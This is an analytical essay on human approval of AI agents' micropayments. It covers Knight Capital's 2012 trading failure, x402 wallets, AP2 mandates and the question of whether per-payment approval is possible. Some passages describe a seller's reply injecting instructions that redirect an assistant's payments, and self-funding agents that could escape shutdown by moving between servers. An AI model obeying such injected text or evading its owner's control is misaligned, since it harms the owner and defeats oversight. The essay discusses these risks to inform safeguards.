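In American share trading, the law specifies what must replace a person's approval. Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes, for example because the price or size is unusual or the order closely resembles other recent ones. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, these checks must be automatic and must run before the trade.

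People still make decisions under this rule, but rarely. They set the limits and review the checks, and once a year the broker's chief executive certifies that the checks comply.

Knight Capital, a broker, violated the rule on 1 August 2012, with severe results. The account below comes from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

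Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. In late July, Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. The function had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the function. When the market opened, the eighth server therefore kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete.

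Over about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. That is nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order and

4,000,000 / 2,700 seconds = about 1,480 trades a second.

Approving each trade in ten seconds would have occupied about 14,800 people. Knight lost over $460 million, or more than $10 million a minute.

People at Knight had chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While looking for the cause, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated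 the old function there too.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. If those positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in

$2,000,000 / ($6,650,000,000 / 2,700) = 0.8 seconds.

Knight's limit might have stopped the router almost at once if the two had been connected, although the account also held positions from other sources. A spending cap written only into an agent's instructions has the same weakness as Knight's limit, because a malfunctioning agent can exceed it. If the wallet enforces the cap, it can refuse to sign any payment that would go over.

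Knight checked orders going into the router but had no adequate check on the orders coming out. The SEC suggested comparing the two. A similar comparison would work for the consultant. Her agent needs 400 facts, so a program that compared the number of facts with the number of payments would detect the error if the agent paid 4,000 times. Her possible loss is also smaller than Knight's in proportion to her means, because Knight could build up positions worth billions before paying for them, whereas an x402 wallet can't spend more than it holds.

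Rare approvals can also be careless. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate, which said only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. He did not notice the error, and eight senior employees had signed reports containing a similar error. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Brokers still make mistakes in applying the rule. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, lists firms that let an exchange set their limits and firms that kept no record of their annual review.

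### One payment per approval on Base

Base MCP has the fewest payments per approval among current agent products, because the user has to approve every action that sends money or signs anything. It connects an AI assistant to the user's wallet through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting assistants to outside tools. CryptoSlate reports that Base MCP launched on 26 May 2026. Coinbase now documents a server at the same address under the name Wallet MCP.

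According to Coinbase's *Wallet MCP*, an x402 purchase takes two calls from the assistant, with a person's decision in between. The assistant first gives the server the seller's web address and a maximum payment. The server gets a quote, checks that it is within the maximum and returns a link where the user reviews and signs the payment. The assistant then calls the server again to complete the purchase. Base's *Approval Mode* instructs assistants to wait for the user to confirm that she has approved before checking the result.

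The consultant would therefore open a link, sign, and return to the conversation 400 times to buy $4.00 of data. If each round took 20 seconds, she would need about 2 hours and 13 minutes. At $25 an hour, that time is worth $55.56. Coinbase acknowledges that the arrangement is "better suited for larger purchases".

Base lets users approve several contract calls at once, such as permitting a lending service to take a token and then depositing it. Either all of the calls succeed or none do. Each paid x402 request still needs its own signature, though Base says it may add other modes later.

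### Signed instructions in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) partly for purchases made while the user is away. According to CryptoSlate, Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that publishes login standards, in April 2026. AP2 relies on signed instructions called mandates, and its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to use them.

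If the user is present, she sees the finished purchase and signs it. If she will be absent, she signs an "open" mandate beforehand, which sets out conditions and includes the agent's public key so that no other program can use the mandate. The agent later finds a purchase and signs a "closed" mandate for it. The seller and the payment companies receive both mandates and check the purchase against her conditions with ordinary code, not a language model. A language model can't run the consent screen either.

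By default, one open mandate is good for one purchase. The agent may not present another until it has received a rejection for the last, which is meant to stop it from using one mandate for several purchases. A condition in AP2's *Payment Mandate* called "agent recurrence" allows reuse. It has an optional maximum number of uses, which amounts to a limit on payments per approval. The consultant could sign these conditions:

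| Condition | Her value | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent recurrence | On demand, at most 400 uses | A 401st payment |
| Allowed payees | Five named sellers | Payment to anyone else |
| Amount range | Up to 2 cents | A 3-cent lookup |
| Budget | $5 in total | Spending beyond $5 |
| Expiry | Midnight | Payments the next day |

Regulation E has no category for an irregular series of payments like hers. AP2's "on demand" setting fits such a series, but AP2 is a technical standard and cannot make a bank or court treat the series as authorised.

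The budget condition works only if somebody keeps a running total of what the agent has spent. This is easy when all 400 payments go through one provider. If the agent split them between two, each provider would see only part of the total, so they would have to share their records.

AP2's units could also cause trouble. AP2 expresses payments in whole cents, so a seller can't charge a tenth of a cent for a single call. The amount range also uses cents, yet one of the published examples has a maximum of 100.50. The budget field doesn't specify a unit, so one program might read 500 as $5 and another as $500. A mistake in a mandate affects every payment made under it, so it can cost much more than a mistake in a single one-cent payment.

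AP2 was built for shopping, and each purchase involves an order signed by the seller, two closed mandates and two receipts. For 400 lookups, that is 2,000 signed documents for $4.00 of data. These documents would be useful in a dispute over a $300 flight, because together they record what the user permitted, what the agent bought and whether the payment went through.

### Mastercard's nine payments

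Mastercard announced Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026 and demonstrated it in the autumn at a Cloudflare conference. A marketing agency, Hype, asked an agent to prepare a campaign for a protein bar and approved a budget for it. According to The Block, the agent bought social media research from AIsa, the data platform that the 30 synchronised Polygon wallets had been paying, and eight images from Cloudflare. It made nine payments to the two providers under that one approval.

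The agent paid through x402 with signed vouchers. Mastercard says sellers can redeem the vouchers in batches and can receive bank money instead of stablecoins. The product is still a pilot that developers can test.

A person could have approved nine payments in a minute and a half, so the demonstration doesn't show how the system would handle thousands. Even at this scale, though, a budget gives a person less control. Someone approving each payment who disliked the style of the first two images could have stopped the other six, but the agency's budget permitted all eight.

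### Default settings at Coinbase and Amazon

Coinbase also sells wallets that let agents pay without the user approving each payment. It said it introduced them because agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point", according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. With Agentic Wallet MCP, the user signs in with a code sent by email and sets two spending limits, one for each call and one for each session. Coinbase's help page gives five cents and $5 as examples. The agent can't change the limits or add money, and it can only pay x402 sellers.

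With those example values, a session that spends all its money contains at least 100 payments, and 500 if every lookup costs a cent. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, a version that developers run with typed commands, also limits each transaction and session. But it lets the agent send money to other people and trade tokens, so the same $5 limit permits more kinds of spending. It also blocks transfers to addresses on US sanctions lists and other high-risk transactions.

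Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a payment service to developers who build agents. AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reports that the service left its trial phase in August 2026 and supports both x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol. The agent spends within a payment session that has an expiry time. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes the spending budget as optional. The sample code sets a budget of $100 for an hour, enough for 10,000 one-cent lookups, or nearly three a second.

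The Paypers lists only two limits for a session, the total and the expiry time. A session meant for 10,000 one-cent lookups would therefore permit a single payment of $100, unless the developer added a separate check. Coinbase's limit on each call would stop that payment.

The sample code doesn't ask the user for anything. A developer's program creates the session, and the developer has to decide when and how the user agrees. AWS also offers an automatic setting that opens or reuses a session with a default limit the developer chose earlier. With this setting, the last human decision might be one a developer made months earlier for a thousand users at once. If every new session starts with the full limit, an agent that opened one each hour could spend $2,400 a day under a $100 limit.

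Other wallets treat a missing limit differently. Circle limits its agent wallets to 100 USDC a month if the owner hasn't set a limit. Fireblocks warns that a funded vault, its term for a wallet, "pays whatever the merchant quotes" unless a rule forbids it. Without such a rule, a person decides only how much money to put in.

### What a decision in advance still does

A click on a single payment does several jobs, and these products preserve some of them better than others.

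| Product | Payments per approval, at one cent each | Limits the total? | Gives consent? | Judges each price? | Notices a bad seller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base MCP | 1 | Only if the user keeps count | Yes, to each payment | Yes | Perhaps, from what the prompt shows |
| AP2, user absent | 1, or as many as she signs for | Yes, with a budget | Yes, in writing | Against a range | Only by excluding sellers she didn't list |
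| Mastercard demonstration | 9, at the prices charged | Yes | Yes, to a budget | Not individually | Not individually |
| Coinbase Agentic Wallet | Up to 500 in a $5 session | Yes | Yes, through her limits | Against a ceiling | Partly, where it screens addresses |
| Amazon payment session | Up to 10,000 for $100 | Yes, if the developer sets a budget | If the developer obtains it | Against the remaining budget | No |

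Standing approval limits total spending well. It also preserves the user's consent when she sets the conditions herself, although a $5 limit records what she wanted much less precisely than an AP2 mandate that specifies sellers and an expiry time.

Prices are harder, because a seller can guess the ceiling and quote just under it. Suppose the consultant copies the ceiling of five cents a call from Coinbase's example, and a seller quotes her agent 4.9 cents for a record that usually sells for one cent. Every payment passes, and her $5 session runs out after 102 records, a quarter of what she needs, at about five times the usual price. A person who knew the usual price would have refused the first quote. A program that checked two other sellers first would have refused it too, but none of these limits makes the agent compare prices.

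Approving payments in advance gives the least protection against bad sellers. A seller can write anything in a paid reply, so Coinbase warns assistants not to obey instructions there to send funds or reveal secrets. On Base MCP, an assistant that obeyed such a message would still need the user's signature to send funds. In Agentic Wallet MCP, the assistant can't send money to an ordinary address, but the message could direct it to another x402 seller run by the same person, and the wallet would pay up to its limits.

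A list of permitted sellers prevents this if the user knows which sellers she wants. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* advertises access to more than 10,000 paid x402 services, and the consultant can't judge them all before her agent starts. If the agent instead asked her about each new seller, each approval would cover an average of 80 payments if the 400 lookups came from five sellers, but only one if every lookup came from a different seller.

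## Is approval of each payment impossible, or a choice about pricing and design?

Approving a budget or a list of sellers leaves the consultant with a few decisions she can make properly. People who call approval of machine payments impossible are talking about the other arrangement, in which she decides on every payment. Their argument usually runs like this:

1. Agents will buy in very small and very numerous units.
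2. Each unit is a separate payment that needs its own decision.
3. A human decision takes a minimum time and costs a minimum sum, however small the payment.
4. So nobody can approve each payment.

Most people who make the argument are building systems in which software decides, so hardly any of them think a person must decide on every unit. If the premises hold, a principal cannot have both an agent that buys this way and a person who approves each payment. She could resolve the conflict by letting software decide or by having the agent buy in larger units.

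### Who makes the argument

Minghui Xu, a researcher at Shandong University, makes the strongest claim that approving each payment is impossible in *The Agent Economy*. Once agents number in the millions, Xu writes, "manual human oversight becomes physically impossible", and "no human could negotiate millions of $0.001 contracts per day". The second statement is true of one person, but about 350 people could approve a million such contracts in an eight-hour day, at ten seconds each. Their wages would total roughly $69,000, for $1,000 of purchases.

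Payment and infrastructure firms make the claim more casually. Joe Lau, a co-founder of Alchemy, which sells tools for building on blockchains, expects machines to pay each other constantly "for things too small to bother a human with" (quoted by Mastercard, 2026, at the launch of Agent Pay for Machines). Akamai, which sells computing capacity and web security, wants agents to pay with "no human-in-the-loop approval". CryptoSlate writes of payments "at frequencies no human approval loop can support". Forrester says one reason micropayments failed for thirty years is that "the payer was human".

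Many of these companies would gain if the claim were true. Alchemy and Akamai serve automated traffic. Fachler, who claims in *x402 on Stellar* that cards, subscriptions and invoices "structurally cannot" handle payments between programs, writes for the foundation that promotes the Stellar blockchain for settling them. Coinbase has the largest stake. According to BTC-ECHO's *Stablecoins statt Netflix-Abo?*, Coinbase receives all the income from the reserves behind USDC held on its platform and half the income from the rest. Its stablecoin revenue was about $307 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of its net revenue. Coinbase's interest is in x402's growth, because today's traffic adds almost nothing to that revenue. If all $56.5 million ever paid through x402 had sat in wallets for a year at 4 per cent, it would have earned about $2.3 million.

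The companies' own examples are milder than their slogans, because a person still approves what the agent does, but earlier and in broader terms. Mastercard describes someone opening a flower shop who asks an agent to build a website. The agent buys a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages within a budget she has set. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) gives Coinbase's example of an agent that finds a better return on a crypto deposit at 3 a.m. and moves the money, with "no approval needed because you've already set permissions and controls".

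Some claims of impossibility are not about approving payments. Avalanche's *The AI Agent Payment Problem*, a lesson for developers, says that human verification makes commerce between machines impossible. By human verification, it means the checks a person passes when opening an account, such as a CAPTCHA, a code sent by phone or proof of identity. These checks happen once per account, however many payments follow.

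### Will agents buy in very small units?

The premise that agents will make too many payments for a person to approve each one is a forecast, and the payment records support it only weakly. After researchers excluded linked wallets, the remaining payers averaged about 45 x402 payments each over 280 days, few enough to approve by hand. BTC-ECHO finds that x402 is used mainly to pay for data and software interfaces, and hardly at all for single articles, although Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, has argued that an agent could buy one article so that its reader doesn't need a monthly subscription.

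Forecasts of future traffic vary enormously. CryptoSlate's most optimistic scenario is 30 million payments a month, or about 12 a second worldwide. At ten seconds each, approving them would take about 520 full-time people. Xu thinks sophisticated systems of agents could plausibly make millions of payments a second. At one million a second, ten million people would have to be approving payments at any given moment. Only at Xu's figure would the task be too much for a large organisation, and no published count of x402 payments comes near it.

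However, the argument holds even if the market is small. If one agent buys 1,000 records in an hour, an owner who takes ten seconds to approve each purchase can't keep up. Low demand is a good reason to doubt that most machine payments are too fast to approve, but it doesn't help an owner whose agent does buy that fast.

She might still ask why her agent should pay for each record separately. Allen and colleagues think the crypto industry has focused on showing that agents can pay with its technology, but has not yet shown with numbers that this is better than centralised alternatives. One such alternative is an account with a monthly bill.

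### Does each unit need its own decision?

The seller decides whether 10,000 calls require 10,000 separate payments. At a tenth of a cent each, the calls come to $10, and the seller could charge for them in at least four ways.

| How the seller charges | What the buyer decides | What she risks |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid credit | To buy $10 of credit | Losing unspent credit if the seller closes |
| Flat subscription | To accept a monthly price | Paying for calls her agent never makes |
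| Monthly invoice | To open an account, and later to pay the bill | A larger bill than she expected |
| A payment for each call | Every call, or a budget for all of them | The price of one call at a time |

Prepaid credit doesn't need a blockchain. At Stripe's standard rate, a $10 top-up by card costs the seller

0.029 × $10 + $0.30 = $0.59,

or 5.9 per cent of the sum. Settling the same 10,000 calls separately on Base would cost between $10.50 and $26. For a buyer who keeps returning to one seller, an ordinary card and a prepaid balance already turn thousands of calls into one human decision at a tolerable price. A blockchain session would cost still less.

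Coinbase promised that x402 would let agents pay for computing as they used it, without subscriptions or credits that people had to manage (Reppel, Dalal and Kim, 2025, *Introducing x402*). Akamai calls prepaid credits and manual invoices "slow, human-shaped payment flows", but they kept the number of human decisions small. A seller who replaces them with a price per call multiplies the payments. Because the number of payments depends on the seller's pricing, it is misleading to cite it as a fixed fact that rules out approval.

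Prepaid credit can also leave a person with too few decisions to make. Suppose the consultant lets a seller refill her balance by $10 whenever it drops below $2. A faulty agent could then keep spending indefinitely on a single approval that she may have given months earlier, so she needs a monthly limit on refills.

Defenders of per-call payment reply that agents are not returning customers. *A402* (2026), a proposal for tying payments more closely to service delivery, argues that subscriptions suit commerce between people, but that agents may have no legal identity, may deal with sellers they have never used before, and need to settle quickly for each piece of work. Fachler points out that without x402 an agent cannot use a paid service unless somebody has already set up a key, entered billing details or subscribed.

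This reply is right about scattered purchases. If the consultant's 400 facts came from 400 sellers, and opening each account took three minutes, she would spend 20 hours on sign-ups, compared with 67 minutes approving the payments. She is better off paying for each fact, and each payment really is separate.

Judging by the records, few buyers so far seem to spread their payments across many sellers. On Solana, almost all payers sent nearly all their payments to a single recipient. Those who were genuine buyers could have bought credit instead. For a buyer who does use many sellers, an intermediary can group the payments. The consultant, for instance, could approve a single balance with AIsa, the data platform, but she would then depend on AIsa's choice of sites and probably pay a margin.

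At the very lowest prices, sellers have to group purchases. One of Xu's examples is an agent that pays $0.0000001 to store a fragment of data. That is a tenth of USDC's smallest unit, so a seller paid in USDC has to charge for at least ten fragments together. It could just as well charge $1 for ten million.

### Does every human decision have a minimum cost?

The third premise is the hardest to dispute. A person can answer a one-tap prompt faster than she can read an invoice, but answering still takes some time. The usual objection is that she doesn't need to see every payment.

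*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a program runs eight checks on everything an agent tries to do with money. The checks cover the size of the payment, the time, the address, the blockchain, the type of operation, whether the agent has paid this recipient before, the minimum balance and the remaining budget. Actions that pass go ahead, and the owner gets a request on her own device for any that fail. She also has to confirm important changes to the rules, such as a higher spending limit, with a fingerprint or other biometric check.

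Wang aims to block or question no more than 5 per cent of legitimate requests, a hypothesis the paper proposes to test. For 1,000 calls, that would mean at most 50 prompts and about eight minutes of the owner's time, compared with two hours and 47 minutes to approve every call. For a million calls a day, it could mean 50,000 prompts, which would occupy 17 people. At that rate, reviewing only the exceptions divides the work by 20, but the work still grows with traffic unless the rules improve.

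Sampling costs less still. If a person looks at a random 5 per cent of payments, the chance that she sees at least one example of a fault that occurs m times is

1 − 0.95^m.

If a person checks a random 5 per cent of payments, the chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault that occurs 60 times, such as an agent repeatedly buying stale records, is about 95 per cent. The chance of seeing a single purchase of somebody's home address is 5 per cent. Sampling is therefore useful for finding repeated faults but unlikely to stop a single harmful payment.

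Neither method is per-payment approval, since at least 950 of the 1,000 calls go ahead without a person approving them. The objection does not refute the premise, because each human decision costs as much as before and there are just fewer of them. Armesto and Kolb do not consider this new, and write that institutions already delegate authority by approving rules instead of every action.

Wang also rejects approval of every API call, arguing that it "defeats the purpose of delegation". This objection concerns what an owner wants rather than what she can do, and it is slightly too strong. A consultant who approved all 400 lookups would lose an hour, but the agent would still have found the sellers, requested the data and written the report.

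The meaning of "approval" has started to change as well. WaaP, which sells wallets for agents, advertises a fresh approval for every transaction, by which it means that one program checks the payment and issues a single-use permission, and another verifies the permission before signing. People approve only high-risk operations, with a tap in the messaging app Telegram. This is a sound design, and the software may well catch things that a tired person would miss, but a customer who read only the advertisement might think she would see each payment.

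### Three meanings of "impossible"

Someone who says nobody can approve each payment could mean that no person could keep up, that approval would cost more than the purchase, or that firms that kept approval would lose business to competitors that dropped it.

Different facts would refute each version of the claim that approval is impossible. Many claims that no person could keep up fail if an organisation can hire more staff, but hiring doesn't help where the answer has to arrive within a second or two. The claim about cost fails if the organisation decides that approval is worth the expense. The claim about rival firms holds only if competitors have dropped approval, customers don't mind, and no rule requires every firm to keep it.

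Four cases show how little the three versions have in common. The table assumes ten seconds for each approval and $25 an hour.

| Case | Could a person keep up? | Would approval cost more than the purchase? | Would a firm that kept it lose business? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-cent calls | Yes, in 2 hours 47 minutes | Yes, about seven times as much | Possibly, depending on what it sells |
| One $10 session with the same seller | Yes, in ten seconds | No, it costs 7 cents | No |
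| An auction that closes in two seconds | No | It depends on the item | Yes, because its bids arrive too late |
| Agents paying other agents | Only if strangers' agents wait for her | Yes, for most of the payments | Probably, because the delays add up |

A buyer can make the same 1,000 requests to a seller, with $10 at risk, through individually paid calls or a session. Approval takes most of an afternoon if the seller charges for each call, but only one look at a deposit if the seller charges through a session.

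Changing prices make it harder for a person to approve each payment. If a company auctions each minute of a powerful computer and closes bidding after two seconds, a person who needs five seconds to decide will miss every auction, and hiring more people won't help. She can still decide beforehand the most she will pay. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a buyer who knows what the minute is worth to her can do no better than bid that amount. One decision, say 30 cents a minute, would then cover any number of auctions until her needs changed, though she would be approving a maximum rather than each price.

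The company could also hold its auctions earlier and leave bidding open for 30 seconds. People could then approve their own bids, though prices would reflect slightly older demand. Only the company can make this change. Without it, a buyer who waits for her staff to approve each bid will lose the computer to other buyers.

Chains of agents raise a problem of authority as well as time. Say the consultant's agent pays another agent $1 for a summary of port traffic. That agent buys from five suppliers, each of which buys from five more, and each of those from another five. Below the consultant's payment there are

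5 + 25 + 125 = 155 payments.

At ten seconds per payment, she could approve them all in 26 minutes if every agent in the chain waited for her. But the agents are spending other people's money, so she has no right to approve those payments, and the sellers may not want her to know who supplies them. If each agent asked its own owner instead, and each owner took 20 minutes to look, the request would pass through four rounds of approval and take an hour and 20 minutes to reach the last suppliers.

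Her fixed price limits her loss to $1, whatever happens further down. It doesn't control where the figures come from, so a supplier at the bottom could be selling stolen data. Wallet rules don't solve this either. Cloudflare announced wallets with spending controls for agents in August 2026, although at the time users could only claim a name. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports that the controls limit single payments but not sequences, leaving developers to deal with combinations.

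Actions that are permitted individually also need to be checked in combination. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an employee who may draft payment instructions and may approve payments, but may not do both in the same piece of work. A company can enforce that rule because it sees both steps. When the agents in a chain have different owners, it's possible that no one sees enough of the sequence to enforce such a rule.

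### Agents that earn what they spend

Most budgets run out, and a person then has to decide whether to provide more money. An agent that earns its own income could make that decision unnecessary. Xu describes agents that pay for computing power and energy with what they earn from their services, so they need no human money. Jin and colleagues consider an agent truly independent only if it can earn and spend, and Reppel and Nickerson look forward to "truly self-sustaining machine economies".

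*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that maintain themselves, sets out when this would work. An agent funds itself if its expected income over some period at least covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

E[R] is expected revenue. The costs are for running the language model (C_inf), outside tools and data (C_tool), servers and storage (C_cloud), blockchain fees (C_tx) and failed attempts (C_retry).

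A hypothetical agent sells 200 freight summaries a day at five cents each and takes in $10. It spends $4 on its model, $3 on 300 one-cent lookups, $1 on a server, 20 cents on fees and 30 cents on retries. These costs total $8.50, leaving a profit of $1.50 a day. The agent buys data 109,500 times a year, though its owner may have made only one decision, when she started it.

The owner can still limit this agent, even though it funds itself. A balance restrains an agent only while somebody else has to refill it, but a spending cap in the wallet works wherever the money came from. She could limit the agent to $9 a day. She could also keep the refill decision by having the wallet send her everything above a small reserve each evening, then deciding each morning whether to fund another day. At ten seconds a morning, that decision would take 7 cents' worth of her time, about a twentieth of the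 agent's daily profit.

A developer could give the agent a wallet with no spending cap and a key that no person holds. It would then be impossible for anyone to approve the agent's payments, however slow or large they were, but only because the developer chose that design.

People could still shut down the server an agent runs on. This would stop all the agent's payments, whatever its balance, but could not block one payment and allow the next. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that an agent at this stage depends on a particular server, or on an account that requires proof of identity. An agent able to move itself to other servers would escape this control. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the possible dangers of combining AI with decentralised systems, and call for research into which of these threats are realistic.

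Experiments with agents that have to support themselves still involve a lot of human work. In *OpenLife* (2026), researchers deployed six agents that had no assigned tasks and were designed to keep themselves going. Each call to a language model used up part of an agent's energy budget, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. Under this pressure, the agents saved, waited and changed strategy. People did not direct the agents day to day, but they created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. They therefore had many chances to step in, though nobody had to approve each expense.

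Writers on self-funding agents also disagree about whether losing approval would be bad. Xu sees this loss as part of the aim, because agents that depend on human intermediaries "remain tools rather than participants". Wang argues instead that agents should be "economically capable but never economically sovereign". But Xu accepts that machines have no drive to survive or prosper and that somebody outside has to specify their goals. On that account, even the most independent agent starts with a person's decision, and the dispute is about how much that person should be able to decide afterwards.

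### Could competition remove approval?

Approval might disappear even where it stays possible, because firms that use it do worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, buy, vote and take part. As AI systems take over those roles, people are needed less and lose influence. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that hand decisions to AI. People can lose influence this way without anyone seizing power or any single step looking dangerous.

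The competitive pressure to stop approving each payment depends on how much of a product's price goes on approval. A research firm that sells a report for $2,000 and approves each of its 1,000 lookups spends about $69 on approval, or 3.5 per cent of the price, which it could probably absorb. If another firm sells automated briefings for $100, each also requiring 1,000 lookups, approval would take 69 per cent of the price, and a rival that set a budget instead could easily undercut it.

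By the same arithmetic, a firm has little reason to drop approval of budgets. Approving a budget for each briefing takes one ten-second decision, which costs 7 cents. Dropping that approval would save almost nothing and remove the firm's protection against a runaway agent. Competition can explain why a firm stops approving each payment, but not why it would drop approval altogether.

Budget limits could still loosen gradually. Each request for more money interrupts somebody, so wallets that send fewer requests will seem more convenient. The consultant might begin with $5 for each report, change to $50 a month to avoid the requests, and later accept a developer's default without reading it. None of these steps is necessary, but each saves her a little trouble. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest here, because she would never at any point choose to give up control.

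WaaP promotes human approval of risky operations as an advantage over Coinbase's wallets, which it describes as having no person in the loop. In Mastercard's announcement, Alfonso Gomez Jordana, a co-founder of the payments company Crossmint, says that agent commerce is now limited by trust rather than capability. In CryptoSlate's pessimistic scenario, wallets keep a person in the loop because of liability, and one prominent theft could bring in regulators before common standards are ready. These examples show that customers may want people involved, but they don't show demand for approval of every one-cent call, since WaaP also lets routine payments through without approval.

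A law can remove the disadvantage by binding every competitor, as the American rule requiring automatic checks before trades does for brokers with direct access to an exchange. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Such a rule would be easier to apply to a regulated payment company than to an owner who holds her own keys and buys from sellers abroad. Kulveit and colleagues also expect governments to come under pressure, because economic power influences politics and a state that slows its firms may fall behind others.

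Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from a similar worry in *Virtual Agent Economies* but put more weight on design. They expect agents to trade at a scale and speed that people cannot directly oversee, in what they call a sandbox economy. On the present course, they expect this economy to arise by accident and to be so closely connected to the ordinary economy that its troubles could easily spread there. They would rather have people design the markets in advance, including auctions that divide resources fairly and systems that hold agents' owners to account. On this view, people influence the trade mainly by setting the market's rules, and approving single payments adds little.

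An optimist could reply to both papers that a person can delegate decisions without losing control. If the consultant's agent reliably does what she wants, a rival's faster agent doesn't threaten her, because her own can be just as fast. It could also warn her that her limits had become too loose. But this reply depends on the agent being reliable, and the security tests in which language models made most of their purchases from false listings give reason to doubt that. A person who can't tell whether her agent is serving her or a seller has not kept control of her decisions.

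How much a firm gives up by keeping human control is also unknown. Wang writes that no earlier study had measured the delay, false alarms and inconvenience caused by enforcing an owner's rules on everything an agent does with money. Wang's target is a median delay of less than 200 milliseconds per payment, with a program applying the rules. If each check took 200 milliseconds, 1,000 calls made one after another would take about three minutes and 20 seconds longer. That delay would hardly matter for a freight report, but a 200-millisecond check would be too slow for an advertising exchange that waits a tenth of a second for bids.
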